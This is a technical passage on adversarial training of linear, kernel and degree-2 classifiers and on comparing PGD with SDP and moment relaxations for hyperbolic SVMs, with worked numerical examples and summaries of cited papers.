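The classifier with weights $(3, -1, 0.5)$ that illustrated the dual-norm formula has margin 2.5 on its example and $\lVert w\rVert_1 = 4.5$. Under $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, its losses on that example are:

| Radius ε | Worst-case margin | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
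|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.079 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.798 | 1.2 |

The norm acts differently here from an ordinary penalty added to the loss, such as $\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 8 makes that penalty eight times as large at any radius. The same scaling lowers the robust logistic loss from 0.403 to 0.004 at radius 0.4, where the example is safe, but raises it from 0.798 to 1.78 at radius 0.6, where a perturbation can cause a misclassification.

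### Alternating attacks and updates

Adversarial training usually alternates between two steps. It attacks the current classifier, then updates the weights on the perturbed examples. For the logistic loss and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the gradient of one example's exact robust loss with respect to $w$ is

$$-\frac{y\,x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)}{1 + e^{\,m - \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1}}.$$

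The gradient of the exact objective is the ordinary logistic gradient at the perturbed input $x - y\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(w)$, so taking one gradient step after each attack is the same as taking a step on the exact objective. Training on attacked inputs differs from training on the exact objective only if it takes several steps before the next attack.

In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) prove that the weights may never converge in the extreme case where each update fully minimises the loss on the current perturbed examples.

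Alternating between attacking the data and retraining on the result may never converge, even with a single feature. Suppose the feature always equals $0.1y$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, and training minimises the hinge loss plus $0.05w^2$. If the weight is positive, the attack moves the feature to $-0.1y$, and the best weight for that data is −1. If the weight is negative, the attack moves the feature to $0.3y$, and the best weight becomes 3. Retraining to the optimum after each attack therefore makes the weight alternate between −1 and 3 forever. The exact objective is $1 + 0.1w + 0.05w^2$ for positive $w$ and $1 + 0.3|w| + 0.05w^2$ for negative $w$, so its minimum is at zero.

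Balcan and colleagues call a feature non-robust if its mean within a class is at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. They assume that the features are independent given the label and that their means in the two classes are opposite. Under full alternation, a positive weight on a non-robust feature is always followed by a zero or negative one, and vice versa. The weights could still shrink to zero, so to rule that out they consider data with one reliable feature and many weak ones whose means are below $\varepsilon/2$. If there are enough weak features and the regularisation is strong enough, the weights on them stay away from zero and the process can't converge.

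They instead substitute the closed-form attack into the loss and minimise the result directly, which they call optimal adversarial training. They prove that its solution gives every non-robust feature a weight of zero. The same classifier is the only one that can appear in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither the adversary nor the learner gains by changing alone. In the one-feature example, the adversary at equilibrium shifts the feature from $0.1y$ to exactly 0, so the learner gains nothing by using it. The full-strength attack overshoots zero and makes the feature informative again, with the opposite sign.

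In an experiment on synthetic data with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, one feature matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak features each had a mean of $0.01y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01. Alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while optimal adversarial training reached 70% on both. The weak features together identify the label almost perfectly, so optimal adversarial training lost 30 points of clean accuracy by ignoring them. This loss comes from the choice of radius, because an adversary with $\varepsilon = 0.02$ can reverse every weak feature's mean.

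In another experiment, linear classifiers learned to separate handwritten 0s from 1s, with five gradient steps per round. In the optimal version, each step used the closed-form attack against the current weights. After ten rounds at radius 64/255, this version's accuracy under attack was about 80%, compared with 20% for alternating training. At radius 96/255, the accuracies were about 50% and 0%.

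With one gradient step per round, the two procedures were about equally robust. This follows from the gradient formula, because both then compute the same update, though Balcan and colleagues call the result surprising. Alternating training's robust accuracy was about 10 points lower with two steps per round than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

### What gradient training converges to

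Gradient descent on the exact objective minimises the robust loss if the steps are small enough. Zou, Frei and Gu (2021), in *Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise*, prove this for any convex, decreasing loss with slope at most 1, and for inputs of norm at most 1. To come within $\tau$ of the loss of a reference classifier $w^\star$, training needs $\lVert w^0 - w^\star\rVert_2^2/(\tau\eta)$ steps of size $\eta$. For $\ell_2$ attacks $\eta$ can be $\tau/16$, but for $\ell_\infty$ attacks the guarantee requires $\tau/(16d)$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If $\tau = 0.1$ and the starting distance is 1, training needs 1,600 steps for $\ell_2$ and about 1.25 million for $\ell_\infty$ on a 784-pixel image.

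A low robust loss doesn't guarantee a low robust error rate when some labels are wrong. Let OPT be the lowest robust error rate of any linear classifier, also called a halfspace. Zou and colleagues make no assumption about which labels are wrong, but they require well-spread inputs, such as normally distributed ones. Up to constants and logarithms, they prove these guarantees:

| Loss | ℓ2 attacks | ℓ∞ attacks, worst case |
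|---|---|---|
| Convex, such as logistic | √OPT | d^¼ √OPT + √d OPT |
| Sigmoidal | OPT | d^¼ OPT |

If OPT is 1%, the guarantee for a convex loss and $\ell_2$ attacks is about 10%. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks on 784 pixels, it is about 81%, which is useless. The sigmoidal loss does better because it never exceeds 2, while a convex loss grows without limit on a mislabelled example far from the boundary. However, the sigmoidal loss isn't convex, and its guarantee holds only if the radius and the best classifier's clean error are small.

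Random label errors are easier to handle than errors an adversary could have chosen. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) shows that when each label flips independently with a fixed probability, efficient robust learning is possible for any $\ell_p$ perturbation and any input distribution.

### Faster solvers for the exact objective

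The exact objective has a kink wherever the norm does, for example wherever a weight crosses zero under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. This slows gradient descent, whose error after $k$ steps shrinks only like $1/\sqrt k$. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, remove the kink by adding a variable $t$ in place of the norm:

$$\min_{w,\,t}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\big(1 + e^{-y_i w^\top x_i + \rho t}\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho t \ge \varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*,$$

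where $\rho$ is a scaling constant. A larger $t$ only raises the loss, so the constraint holds with equality at the optimum and the solution doesn't change. The loss is now smooth, and the kink has moved into a convex constraint.

PGD then updates the pair $(w, t)$ instead of a perturbation, projecting the pair back onto the constraint set after each gradient step. With $p$ weights, each projection takes on the order of $p$ operations for $\ell_2$ attacks and $p\log p$ for $\ell_\infty$. The error after $k$ steps shrinks like $1/k$, or like $1/k^2$ with momentum. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.001 takes about a million steps on the original objective, a thousand on the smooth one, and 32 on the smooth one with momentum. For large training sets, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend SAGA, which uses one example per step and reduces the resulting noise.

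They compared running times with CVXPY, a general convex solver, only for regression, where they use a different algorithm. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, their solver finished in under five minutes, while CVXPY had not converged after a day.

### Large steps

In practice, people rarely use step sizes as small as the guarantees require. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice) analyses gradient descent on the robust logistic loss with any constant step size, assuming that some linear classifier is correct on every perturbed training example. Under this assumption, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, so the useful question is which direction the weights grow in.

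Under adversarial training, the weights converge to the direction that maximises the smallest worst-case margin among weight vectors of Euclidean length 1. For example, suppose the inputs are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14)$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, both with label +1, and $\varepsilon = \tfrac14$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Ordinary training converges to the direction $(0.89, 0.45)$, where the smallest worst-case margin is 0.224. Adversarial training converges to $(1, 0)$, where it is 0.25. The adversary can reduce the first input's second coordinate to 0, so putting weight on that coordinate does not increase that input's worst-case margin.

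Convergence is very slow. The distance to the final direction shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, and this example shows that the rate can't be improved. That ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

For each fixed dataset, the loss falls roughly as $1/t$, but no single rate covers all datasets. For any number of steps $T$ above $64/\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ below 2, there is a dataset on which the loss after $T$ steps is above a fixed positive constant, whatever the step size. This dataset has one example, whose first coordinate is 2 and whose other $16T^4$ coordinates are all smaller than $\varepsilon$. The weights on these small coordinates keep jumping across zero, much like the weight in the one-feature example. With large steps these jumps add up to a large loss, and with small steps the first weight grows too slowly. If training continues,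 the loss rises again infinitely often.

This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the example needs 1.6 billion tiny coordinates when $T = 100$ and the result concerns gradient steps on the objective with the kink. For the smooth version, the standard guarantee for projected gradient descent doesn't depend on the number of coordinates. On the same example with $\varepsilon = 1$, this guarantee bounds the robust loss by about 0.18 after 100 steps.

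The limiting direction depends on both the objective and the optimiser. Gradient descent favours a large worst-case margin relative to the weights' Euclidean length, but tolerance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks depends on the margin relative to $\lVert w\rVert_1$. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) find in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that the choice of algorithm or architecture can significantly change a model's robustness after training on the robust objective. According to *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), a suitable optimiser can give an overparametrised linear model some guaranteed robustness even without adversarial training.

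### Training without a formula

When the features are products or other non-linear functions of the inputs, the training loss must use an estimate of the worst case, which can mislead training. For the classifier with three inputs, weight $s$ on each pairwise product and constant 1.25, the true worst attack value on the clean input at the origin is $s$. The semidefinite bound is $1.5s$, while PGD started at the origin stays there and gives an estimate of 0.

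| Weight s | Logistic loss with PGD from the origin | True robust loss | Loss with the semidefinite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.91 | 3.29 |

With this PGD estimate, the training objective does not penalize a large $s$, even when the classifier is easy to attack. Random starts would fix this particular case.

The semidefinite bound instead overestimates the robust loss. For the classifier with $s = 1$, which is safe, the computed loss is 0.83, but the true robust loss is only 0.58. A classifier that outputs 0 for every input has a logistic loss of 0.69, so training on the bound would favour it over the safe classifier. A loose bound can therefore reduce accuracy, because training discards useful features that can't be proved safe with the bound. Zou and colleagues note that minimising an upper bound doesn't guarantee that the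 resulting classifier will have non-trivial robust accuracy. However, a low final bound proves that the robust loss is low on the training examples, whereas a low PGD loss does not.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine scores an input by a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples, $f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i K(x, x_i)$, so it is a linear classifier on fixed features. But the score is usually a non-convex function of the input. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues looked for a way to train such models adversarially in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026).

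Earlier methods bounded the attack in feature space by enclosing the features of all permitted inputs in a Euclidean ball and letting the adversary pick any point in it. Yadav and colleagues say this bound is often over-conservative, because most points in the ball don't correspond to any input. Take a classifier $f(x) = K(x, c)$ that measures similarity to one stored point $c$ with a Gaussian kernel, so that $f(c) = 1$. If the worst permitted perturbation of $c$ lowers the similarity to 0.98, the true damage is 0.02. The same perturbation moves the feature vector by $\sqrt{2 - 2(0.98)} = 0.2$, and a ball of that radius allows damage of 0.2, ten times the true damage.

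Their replacement approximates the score near each training example by its tangent. The dual-norm formula then applies to the gradient, and the objective becomes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\ell\big(y_i f(x_i)\big) + L\,\varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla f(x_i)\rVert_*\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert f\rVert^2,$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss, 1 for the logistic loss. Using $L$ instead of the actual slope at each example keeps the two-class problem convex. With more than two classes, their version of the problem is not convex.

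This penalty is not a strict bound. In the Gaussian example, the gradient at $c$ is zero, so the penalty captures none of the 0.02 damage. The penalty can also be far too high. A linear score has no tangent error, but the penalty applies the steepest slope to every example. For the classifier with weights $(3, -1, 0.5)$ at radius 0.4, it gives $0.079 + 1.8 = 1.88$, while the exact robust loss is 0.403.

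In the experiments, this training made Gaussian kernel classifiers more robust. Yadav and colleagues estimated the smallest perturbation that would fool each model on 388 clothing images from the FashionMNIST test set that all their models classified correctly. The adversarially trained kernel classifier was the hardest to fool, but it had the lowest clean accuracy of the models compared on that dataset.

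Kernel classifiers did surprisingly well even without adversarial training. On KMNIST, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier trained with the logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy at radius 40/255, while two adversarially trained neural networks kept 28.0% and 20.1%. These figures come from attacks on the cross-entropy loss, and attacks on the score differences might lower them.

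Classifiers built on random features that approximate the Laplacian kernel looked robust to PGD, but a gradient-free attack lowered their accuracy substantially. Some of these features oscillate so fast that the local gradient gives little information about the effect of a full-sized step. PGD would therefore be a poor choice for computing such a classifier's training loss.

### Robust learning of degree-2 classifiers

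For classifiers of degree two, the semidefinite attack can be used in a training algorithm with a guarantee. Awasthi and colleagues use the fact that the score is linear in the classifier's coefficients. For a fixed perturbation $z$, requiring example $i$ to be classified correctly at $x_i + z$ therefore places a linear constraint on the coefficients. Robust training means finding coefficients that satisfy these constraints for every example and every permitted perturbation.

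There are infinitely many constraints, but the ellipsoid method doesn't need a list. It only needs a separation oracle, a routine that takes proposed coefficients and returns a constraint they violate, if there is one. An attack does exactly this:

1. The ellipsoid method proposes coefficients.
2. If the classifier gets a clean training example wrong, that example supplies the violated constraint.
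3. Otherwise, the semidefinite attack runs on each training example.
4. A successful perturbation gives a violated constraint, and the method discards all coefficients on the wrong side of it. If every attack fails, training stops.

In the three-input example, the attack $(1, 1, -1)$ on the origin gives the constraint $b + w_{12} - w_{23} - w_{13} > 0$. Alternating training discards old attacks when it computes new ones, so it can cycle. The ellipsoid method keeps shrinking the region of possible coefficients, so it can't return to a region it has ruled out.

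The attack is approximate because rounding can enlarge the perturbation by a factor $\gamma$ of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ inputs. Awasthi and colleagues therefore run it at radius $\varepsilon/\gamma$, so that every perturbation it returns is within $\varepsilon$. If some degree-2 classifier has no robust errors at radius $\varepsilon$, then with high probability their algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a degree-2 classifier with no robust training errors at radius $\varepsilon/\gamma$. For linear classifiers $\gamma$ is 1, so the guarantee holds at the full radius $\varepsilon$.

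With enough training data, the guarantee extends to new examples. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of coefficients divided by the square of the allowed error rate. For 784 pixels and an error rate of 5%, this is about 123 million examples, ignoring constant factors, so the result is mainly theoretical. The guarantee also assumes that a perfectly robust classifier exists, which rules out the label noise that Zou and colleagues allow.

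Some loss of radius is unavoidable for an efficient algorithm. Awasthi and colleagues prove this by constructing a set of about $n^2$ examples on which every robust classifier must be close to a chosen polynomial. A learner that always finds a robust classifier when one exists would then solve the underlying quadratic programming problem. The construction is needed because, even if a given classifier is hard to attack, training could otherwise find a different one that is easy to check, such as a constant classifier, which is perfectly robust on a single training example.

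If quadratic programming is hard to approximate within a factor $\eta$, any efficient learning algorithm must lose a factor of order $\sqrt\eta$ in the radius, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem efficiently. The known hardness result of $\log^c n$ makes this loss of order $\log^{c/2} n$, compared with the algorithm's $\sqrt{\log n}$. If no loss in the radius is allowed, it is hard even to find a classifier whose robust error rate is a constant below 25%.

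### Limiting the average perturbation

All the objectives above give the adversary the same limit on every example. Distributionally robust training instead limits how far the whole data distribution may move, so the adversary can perturb some examples more and others less. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, make the relation exact for the squared loss. They measure the movement by the $p$-Wasserstein distance, the $p$-th root of the average $p$-th power of the distance moved. For $p$ from 2 to infinity, the worst-case loss is

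$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n \ge 0}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(|r_i| + t_i\lVert w\rVert_*\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $r_i$ is the clean error on example $i$ and $t_i$ is the perturbation budget that the adversary assigns to it. At $p = \infty$, every example has the budget $\varepsilon$ and the objective is ordinary adversarial training. At $p = 2$ with $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, it is equivalent to the square-root Lasso, a regression method that adds a multiple of $\lVert w\rVert_1$ to the root of the mean squared error.

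Suppose two examples have clean errors of 3 and 1, with $\lVert w\rVert_* = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 1$. Adversarial training gives each example a budget of 1, and the loss is $(4^2 + 2^2)/2 = 10$. Under the distributionally robust objective with $p = 2$, the adversary maximizes the loss with budgets of 1.34 and 0.45, in proportion to the errors, and the loss is 10.47. Equal budgets are always allowed, so the distributionally robust loss is never lower than the adversarial loss at the same $\varepsilon$.

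The worst-case squared loss is infinite when $p < 2$, because the adversary can move a tiny share of the data extremely far. The logistic loss grows only linearly, so its worst case is finite even at $p = 1$, which limits the plain average of the perturbation sizes. This worst-case loss equals the clean loss plus $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_*$, an ordinary penalty outside the loss. For the classifier with weights $(3, -1, 0.5)$ at radius 0.4, it is again 1.88, compared with 0.403 for the exact robust loss. The exact robust loss is therefore the better choice for someone who expects every input to face the same limit, since the average limit guards against much larger changes to a few inputs.

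For regression, both kinds of limit let one choose a good radius without knowing how noisy the data are, which is a practical advantage over the standard Lasso. Stefansson and colleagues prove that this is possible for every $p$ from 2 to infinity. Ribeiro and colleagues tested such a default radius for adversarial training. On the wheat data, the model explained 35% of the variance, compared with 38% for a Lasso tuned by cross-validation. When they perturbed the test inputs of seven other datasets by up to 0.2 per feature, adversarial training did better than the Lasso on all seven.

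## Training in hyperbolic space with all three methods

PGD and convex relaxations can also be compared as training methods. Yang and colleagues trained the same kind of linear classifier in hyperbolic space with PGD, an SDP and an order-2 moment relaxation. Training in this space is non-convex even without an adversary. The relaxations often gave more accurate classifiers than PGD, but their lower bounds are too loose to show how close those classifiers are to optimal.

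### Linear classifiers on a hyperboloid

The number of nodes in a tree usually grows exponentially with distance from the root, and the room around a point in hyperbolic space also grows exponentially with distance. A circle of radius 10 has a circumference of about 69,000 in the hyperbolic plane and 63 in the ordinary plane. Even two hyperbolic dimensions can therefore hold a large tree with little distortion.

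One standard set of coordinates places $d$-dimensional hyperbolic space on a curved surface in $d+1$ ordinary dimensions. It uses the Minkowski product

$$u * v = u_0v_0 - u_1v_1 - \dots - u_dv_d .$$

The surface, called a hyperboloid, contains every point $x$ with $x * x = 1$ and $x_0 > 0$. In two dimensions the origin is $(1,0,0)$, and $(\cosh t, \sinh t, 0)$ lies at distance $t$ from it.

A linear classifier in hyperbolic space labels a point $x$ by the sign of $w * x$. This is an ordinary linear classifier on the $d+1$ coordinates of $x$, and its boundary is the hyperbolic version of a straight line. If $w * w \ge 0$, the boundary does not intersect the hyperboloid, so every point gets the same label.

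Cho, DeMeo and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Margin Classification in Hyperbolic Space*, derived the distance $\delta$ from a point to the boundary. With a positive sign for correctly classified points, it satisfies

$$\sinh \delta = \frac{y\,(w * x)}{\sqrt{-w * w}} .$$

They used this formula to adapt the support vector machine (SVM), which picks the boundary farthest from its nearest training point. The distance to that point is the geometric margin, while the plain margin is still the score times the label.

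The hyperbolic SVM did modestly better than an ordinary SVM in tests. On a network of 105 political books embedded in two hyperbolic dimensions, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for an ordinary SVM on the same coordinates. An ordinary SVM on a 25-dimensional Euclidean embedding reached 0.37.

### Why the training problem looks non-convex

Scaling $w$ doesn't move the boundary, so the scale can be chosen to give the nearest point a plain margin of 1. Let $G$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $-1, 1, \dots, 1$, so that $w^\top G w = -w * w$. Maximising the geometric margin then means solving

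$$\min_w \; \tfrac12 w^\top G w \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i(w * x_i) \ge 1, \quad w^\top G w > 0 .$$

If $G$ were the identity matrix, this would be the ordinary SVM, which is convex. The $-1$ in $G$ makes the objective curve downwards in $w_0$ and makes the last constraint non-convex. For example, $w^\top G w = 3$ at both $(1,2,0)$ and $(1,-2,0)$, but $w^\top G w = -1$ at their average, $(1,0,0)$.

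The $-1$ also causes trouble for PGD. A gradient step of size 0.001 on $\tfrac12 w^\top G w$ multiplies $w_0$ by 1.001 and the other weights by 0.999. Starting from $w = (0.1, 1, 0)$, these steps alone would reach $w^\top G w = 0$ after about 1,150 iterations, and the classifier would then give every point the same label. The gradients from the training examples normally counteract this, but if one class is small, its gradients may be too weak.

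Real data often can't be separated perfectly, so the version used in practice allows errors at a cost. Cho and colleagues charge each point $\max\{0, \sinh^{-1}(1) - \sinh^{-1}(m)\}$, where $m$ is its plain margin. Yang and colleagues need polynomials for their relaxations, so they replace this curve with its tangent at $m = 1$. Their problem is

$$\min_{w,\,\xi} \; \tfrac12 w^\top G w + C\sum_{i=1}^n \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \xi_i \ge 0, \quad y_i(w * x_i) \ge 1 - \sqrt2\,\xi_i, \quad w^\top G w \ge 0 ,$$

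where $\xi_i$ is the charge for point $i$ and $C$ sets the price of errors.

### Why the SDP bound ignores the margin term

The SDP replaces $ww^\top$ with a matrix $W$, so the first term of the objective becomes $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(GW)$. The only constraints on $W$ are that $\mathrm{Tr}(GW) \ge 0$, which replaces the original problem's last constraint, and that $W - ww^\top$ is positive semidefinite.

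This constrains $W$ too weakly. If $w^\top G w > 0$, adding $w^\top G w$ to the top-left entry of $ww^\top$ gives an allowed matrix with $\mathrm{Tr}(GW) = 0$. If $w^\top G w < 0$, adding $-w^\top G w$ to another diagonal entry does the same. The relaxation can therefore always set the margin term to zero, which leaves a linear program that minimises the total penalty $\sum_i \xi_i$.

Two points at distance 1 on either side of the origin show the effect: $(1.543, 1.175, 0)$ with label +1 and $(1.543, -1.175, 0)$ with label −1. With no errors allowed, the best weights are $w = (0, -0.851, 0)$, which give a geometric margin of 1 and an objective of 0.362. The SDP solution has the same weights but $W = \mathrm{diag}(0.724, 0.724, 0)$, so its bound is 0.

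On any separable dataset the bound is 0, because a large enough multiple of any separating $w$ makes every charge zero. If the rounded classifier has loss $\hat f$, the relative gap is then

$$\eta = \frac{\hat f}{1 + \hat f},$$

which approaches 1 when the loss is large. In that case the gap of even an optimal classifier can be close to 1.

The same argument explains why the SDP was less sensitive to $C$ than PGD. Without the margin term, $C$ only scales the objective, so it does not change the optimal $w$. $C$ can still affect the final classifier because the rounding step chooses among several candidates by their loss.

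### What the moment relaxation can and can't add

With 100 training points in two dimensions, there are 103 unknowns (three weights and 100 slack variables). The full order-2 moment matrix therefore has 5,460 rows, and the relaxation has about 5.2 million moments.

Yang and colleagues avoid this size by using the problem's structure. Each slack variable $\xi_i$ appears with the weights $w$ but never with another slack variable, so the unknowns can be split into one group per training point, containing $w$ and $\xi_i$. Each group has four unknowns and a matrix with 15 rows, so 100 small blocks replace the large matrix. The moments of $w$ must be the same in every block, which leaves 3,535 distinct moments.

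One would expect the extra conditions to tighten the bound, but in exact arithmetic they can't. A lower bound $t$ needs an identity of the form

$$\tfrac12 w^\top G w + C\sum_i \xi_i - t = \sigma_0 + \sum_i \sigma_i g_i + \sum_i \tau_i \xi_i + \theta\, w^\top G w ,$$

where $g_i = y_i(w * x_i) + \sqrt2\,\xi_i - 1$ and all the multipliers are sums of squares. At order 1, $\sigma_i$, $\tau_i$ and $\theta$ are constants. The quadratic part of $\sigma_0$ is then $(\tfrac12 - \theta)\,w^\top G w$, which must never be negative. Since $w^\top G w$ takes both signs, $\theta$ has to be $\tfrac12$, and the margin term cancels.

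Order 2 allows quadratic multipliers, but they must still be constants because the left side has degree two and the highest-degree terms on the right can't cancel. They can't cancel because the unknowns can grow without limit in directions where every $g_i$, every $\xi_i$ and $w^\top G w$ grow together, and no product on the right is negative in those directions. The same reasoning applies at every order. The feasible set also has an interior, so the moment relaxation has the same value as this dual problem, which is the SDP's bound.

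The usual guarantee that higher orders converge doesn't apply, because it requires a bounded set. Adding upper limits on the weights and charges would restore the guarantee.

A more direct remedy is to multiply the constraints of two points with opposite labels. In the two-point example both plain margins are at least 1, so their product is too. In terms of $W$, with rows and columns numbered from 0, this condition reads

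$$1.381\,W_{11} - 2.381\,W_{00} \ge 1 .$$

It implies that $\mathrm{Tr}(GW) \ge 0.724$, which raises the SDP's bound from 0 to the exact value of 0.362. With charges included, such a product contains $\xi_i\xi_j$ terms, which are exactly the terms that the star-shaped relaxation leaves out.

### Accuracy, gaps and running times

Yang and colleagues tested all three methods on synthetic and real data in two-dimensional hyperbolic space. They ran PGD from the solution of an ordinary SVM with a step size of 0.001, making 2,000 passes on synthetic data and 4,000 on real data. They solved both relaxations with a commercial interior-point solver. Each accuracy is an average over five train-test splits. For datasets with several classes, the table reports results from one classifier per class, trained against all the others.

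| Dataset | Accuracy: PGD | SDP | Moment | Gap: SDP | Moment | Seconds: PGD | SDP | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 (synthetic) | 96.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.998 | 0.064 | 2.2 | 0.95 | 40 |
| Tree 2 (synthetic) | 96.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.021 | 2.2 | 0.92 | 51 |
| Olsson (cells) | 74.3% | 79.6% | 81.2% | 0.412 | 0.098 | 7.7 | 0.74 | 107 |
| Paul (blood cells) | 54.9% | 53.7% | 64.7% | 0.448 | 0.086 | 34 | 23 | 1,487 |
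| Moignard (blood cells) | 63.4% | 63.7% | 63.8% | 0.033 | 0.040 | 9.7 | 13 | 368 |
| Football (college teams) | 40.9% | 32.2% | 37.4% | 0.343 | 0.100 | 5.9 | 0.58 | 21 |

On Paul, the moment relaxation leads by about ten points, which is several times the variation between splits. On football, PGD did best, but its lead over the moment relaxation is smaller than the standard deviation of 4.4 points.

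On tree 2, PGD failed in the way the drift towards $w^\top G w = 0$ suggests. In the split Yang and colleagues plotted, its boundary was a tiny circle with no data inside, so every point received the same label. PGD's accuracy was 96.3% in all five splits, so that figure is probably just the share of points in the larger class.

The relaxations lost most of their advantage when Yang and colleagues instead trained one classifier for each pair of classes and combined them by voting. With voting, PGD, SDP and moment reached accuracies of 67.0%, 68.9% and 68.5% on Paul, and 93.4%, 94.0% and 94.4% on Olsson. PGD with voting beat the moment relaxation without voting on both datasets. Pairwise training is therefore worth trying before a moment relaxation when there are several classes.

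Pairwise training also made larger datasets feasible. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD reached 94.4% in under five minutes per split. The SDP reached 95.3% in 47 minutes, and the moment relaxation reached 95.2% in over three and a half hours.

### Better accuracy is not proof of a better optimum

The evidence is mixed on whether the relaxations found better optima and PGD got stuck. On two-class synthetic data, the rounded classifiers from both relaxations tended to be more accurate than PGD's but generally had a higher training loss, so the gain in accuracy there must come from something other than a lower loss.

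The small gaps of the moment relaxation don't settle the question either. Tree 1 is almost certainly separable, because two methods classified every held-out point correctly, so its true relaxed bound should be 0. If so, the SDP's gap of 0.998 means its classifier had a loss of about 620, and the moment relaxation's gap of 0.064 means its classifier had a loss of 0.068. The moment relaxation would then have produced much better weights, but no tighter a bound.

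The formula for $\eta$ also makes small losses look nearly optimal. If the whole loss of 0.068 comes from the margin term, the geometric margin is 1.72. A bound of 0 can't rule out a classifier with half that loss, which would have a geometric margin of 2.05.

Flat extension, the rank test for an exact answer, failed in these experiments, so it did not certify optimality. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe the small gaps as approximately certifying the moment solutions. The values their solver reports may differ from the exact bound because the moments can grow without limit and the solver has to stop at some point.

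The two relaxations also used different rounding methods. For the SDP, the software tried the leading eigenvector of $W$, ten random draws, the scaled columns of $W$ and $w$ itself, and kept the candidate with the lowest loss. For the moment relaxation, it used the averages of the weights. A fairer test of the bounds would have compared each with the best classifier from any of the three methods. It would also have given a gap for PGD, which Yang and colleagues don't report.

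Replacing the loss with its tangent also makes the comparison less direct. At a plain margin of −100, the original loss is 6.2 and the tangent gives 71. Plain margins of this size can occur because coordinates grow exponentially with distance from the origin. A bound for the tangent version is therefore not a bound for the problem Cho and colleagues posed. They also wrote their PGD code, which Yang and colleagues adapted, for the original loss.

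Whether the comparison is fair to PGD depends on the settings used. On Olsson, PGD's accuracy rose from 54.2% at $C = 0.1$ to 58.3% at $C = 1$ and 74.3% at $C = 10$, the largest value tried. With a fixed step size, a larger $C$ also means larger steps in response to errors, so some of these runs may have been too short.

The version published in April 2025 keeps the 2024 preprint's main results and adds a test of PGD from 100 random starts. The best of these reached 93.6% on tree 1, 54.1% on Paul and 76.2% on Olsson, beating the single start from an ordinary SVM only on Olsson. One moment run never took more than about 43 times as long as one PGD run, so the 100 PGD runs had more time in total than one moment run. But the test varied only the starting point. According to the published version, a thorough search over step sizes and other settings might let PGD match or beat the moment relaxation.

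It also limits the claim of better accuracy to most of the two-dimensional datasets with one classifier per class. For large datasets, Yang and colleagues now recommend PGD.

### A robust version that nobody has tested

None of these classifiers was trained against an adversary. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues propose a robust version, which they did not implement.

Perturbing a point's coordinates directly would usually move it off the hyperboloid. The space around the origin is therefore flattened first, so that a point at distance $r$ from the origin becomes an ordinary vector of length $r$ in the same direction. The adversary changes each coordinate of this vector by at most $\rho$, and the result is mapped back to the hyperboloid.

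The map back is curved, so they replace it with its tangent. If $J_i$ is the matrix of its derivatives at point $i$, the perturbed point is approximately $x_i + J_iz$ with $\lVert z\rVert_\infty \le \rho$. The plain margin then changes by $-y_i\,z^\top J_i^\top G w$, which is linear in $z$. The dual-norm formula gives the worst case, and each constraint becomes

$$y_i(w * x_i) - \rho\,\lVert (GJ_i)^\top w\rVert_1 \ge 1 - \sqrt2\,\xi_i .$$

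The added term is convex in $w$, so it causes no new difficulty for the relaxations. The SDP still loses its margin term, for the same reason as before, and reduces to a linear program. However, unlike the ordinary SDP on separable data, the robust constraint favours boundaries that stay away from the data.

The proposal has two weaknesses. First, how far the adversary can move a point depends on where the point lies. At distance $r$ from the origin, a small change of $\rho$ towards or away from the origin moves the point by $\rho$. A sideways change moves it by about $\rho\,\sinh(r)/r$, which is $1.2\rho$ at distance 1 and $15\rho$ at distance 5. If the root of a tree is at the origin, the adversary can move the leaves much farther than the root.

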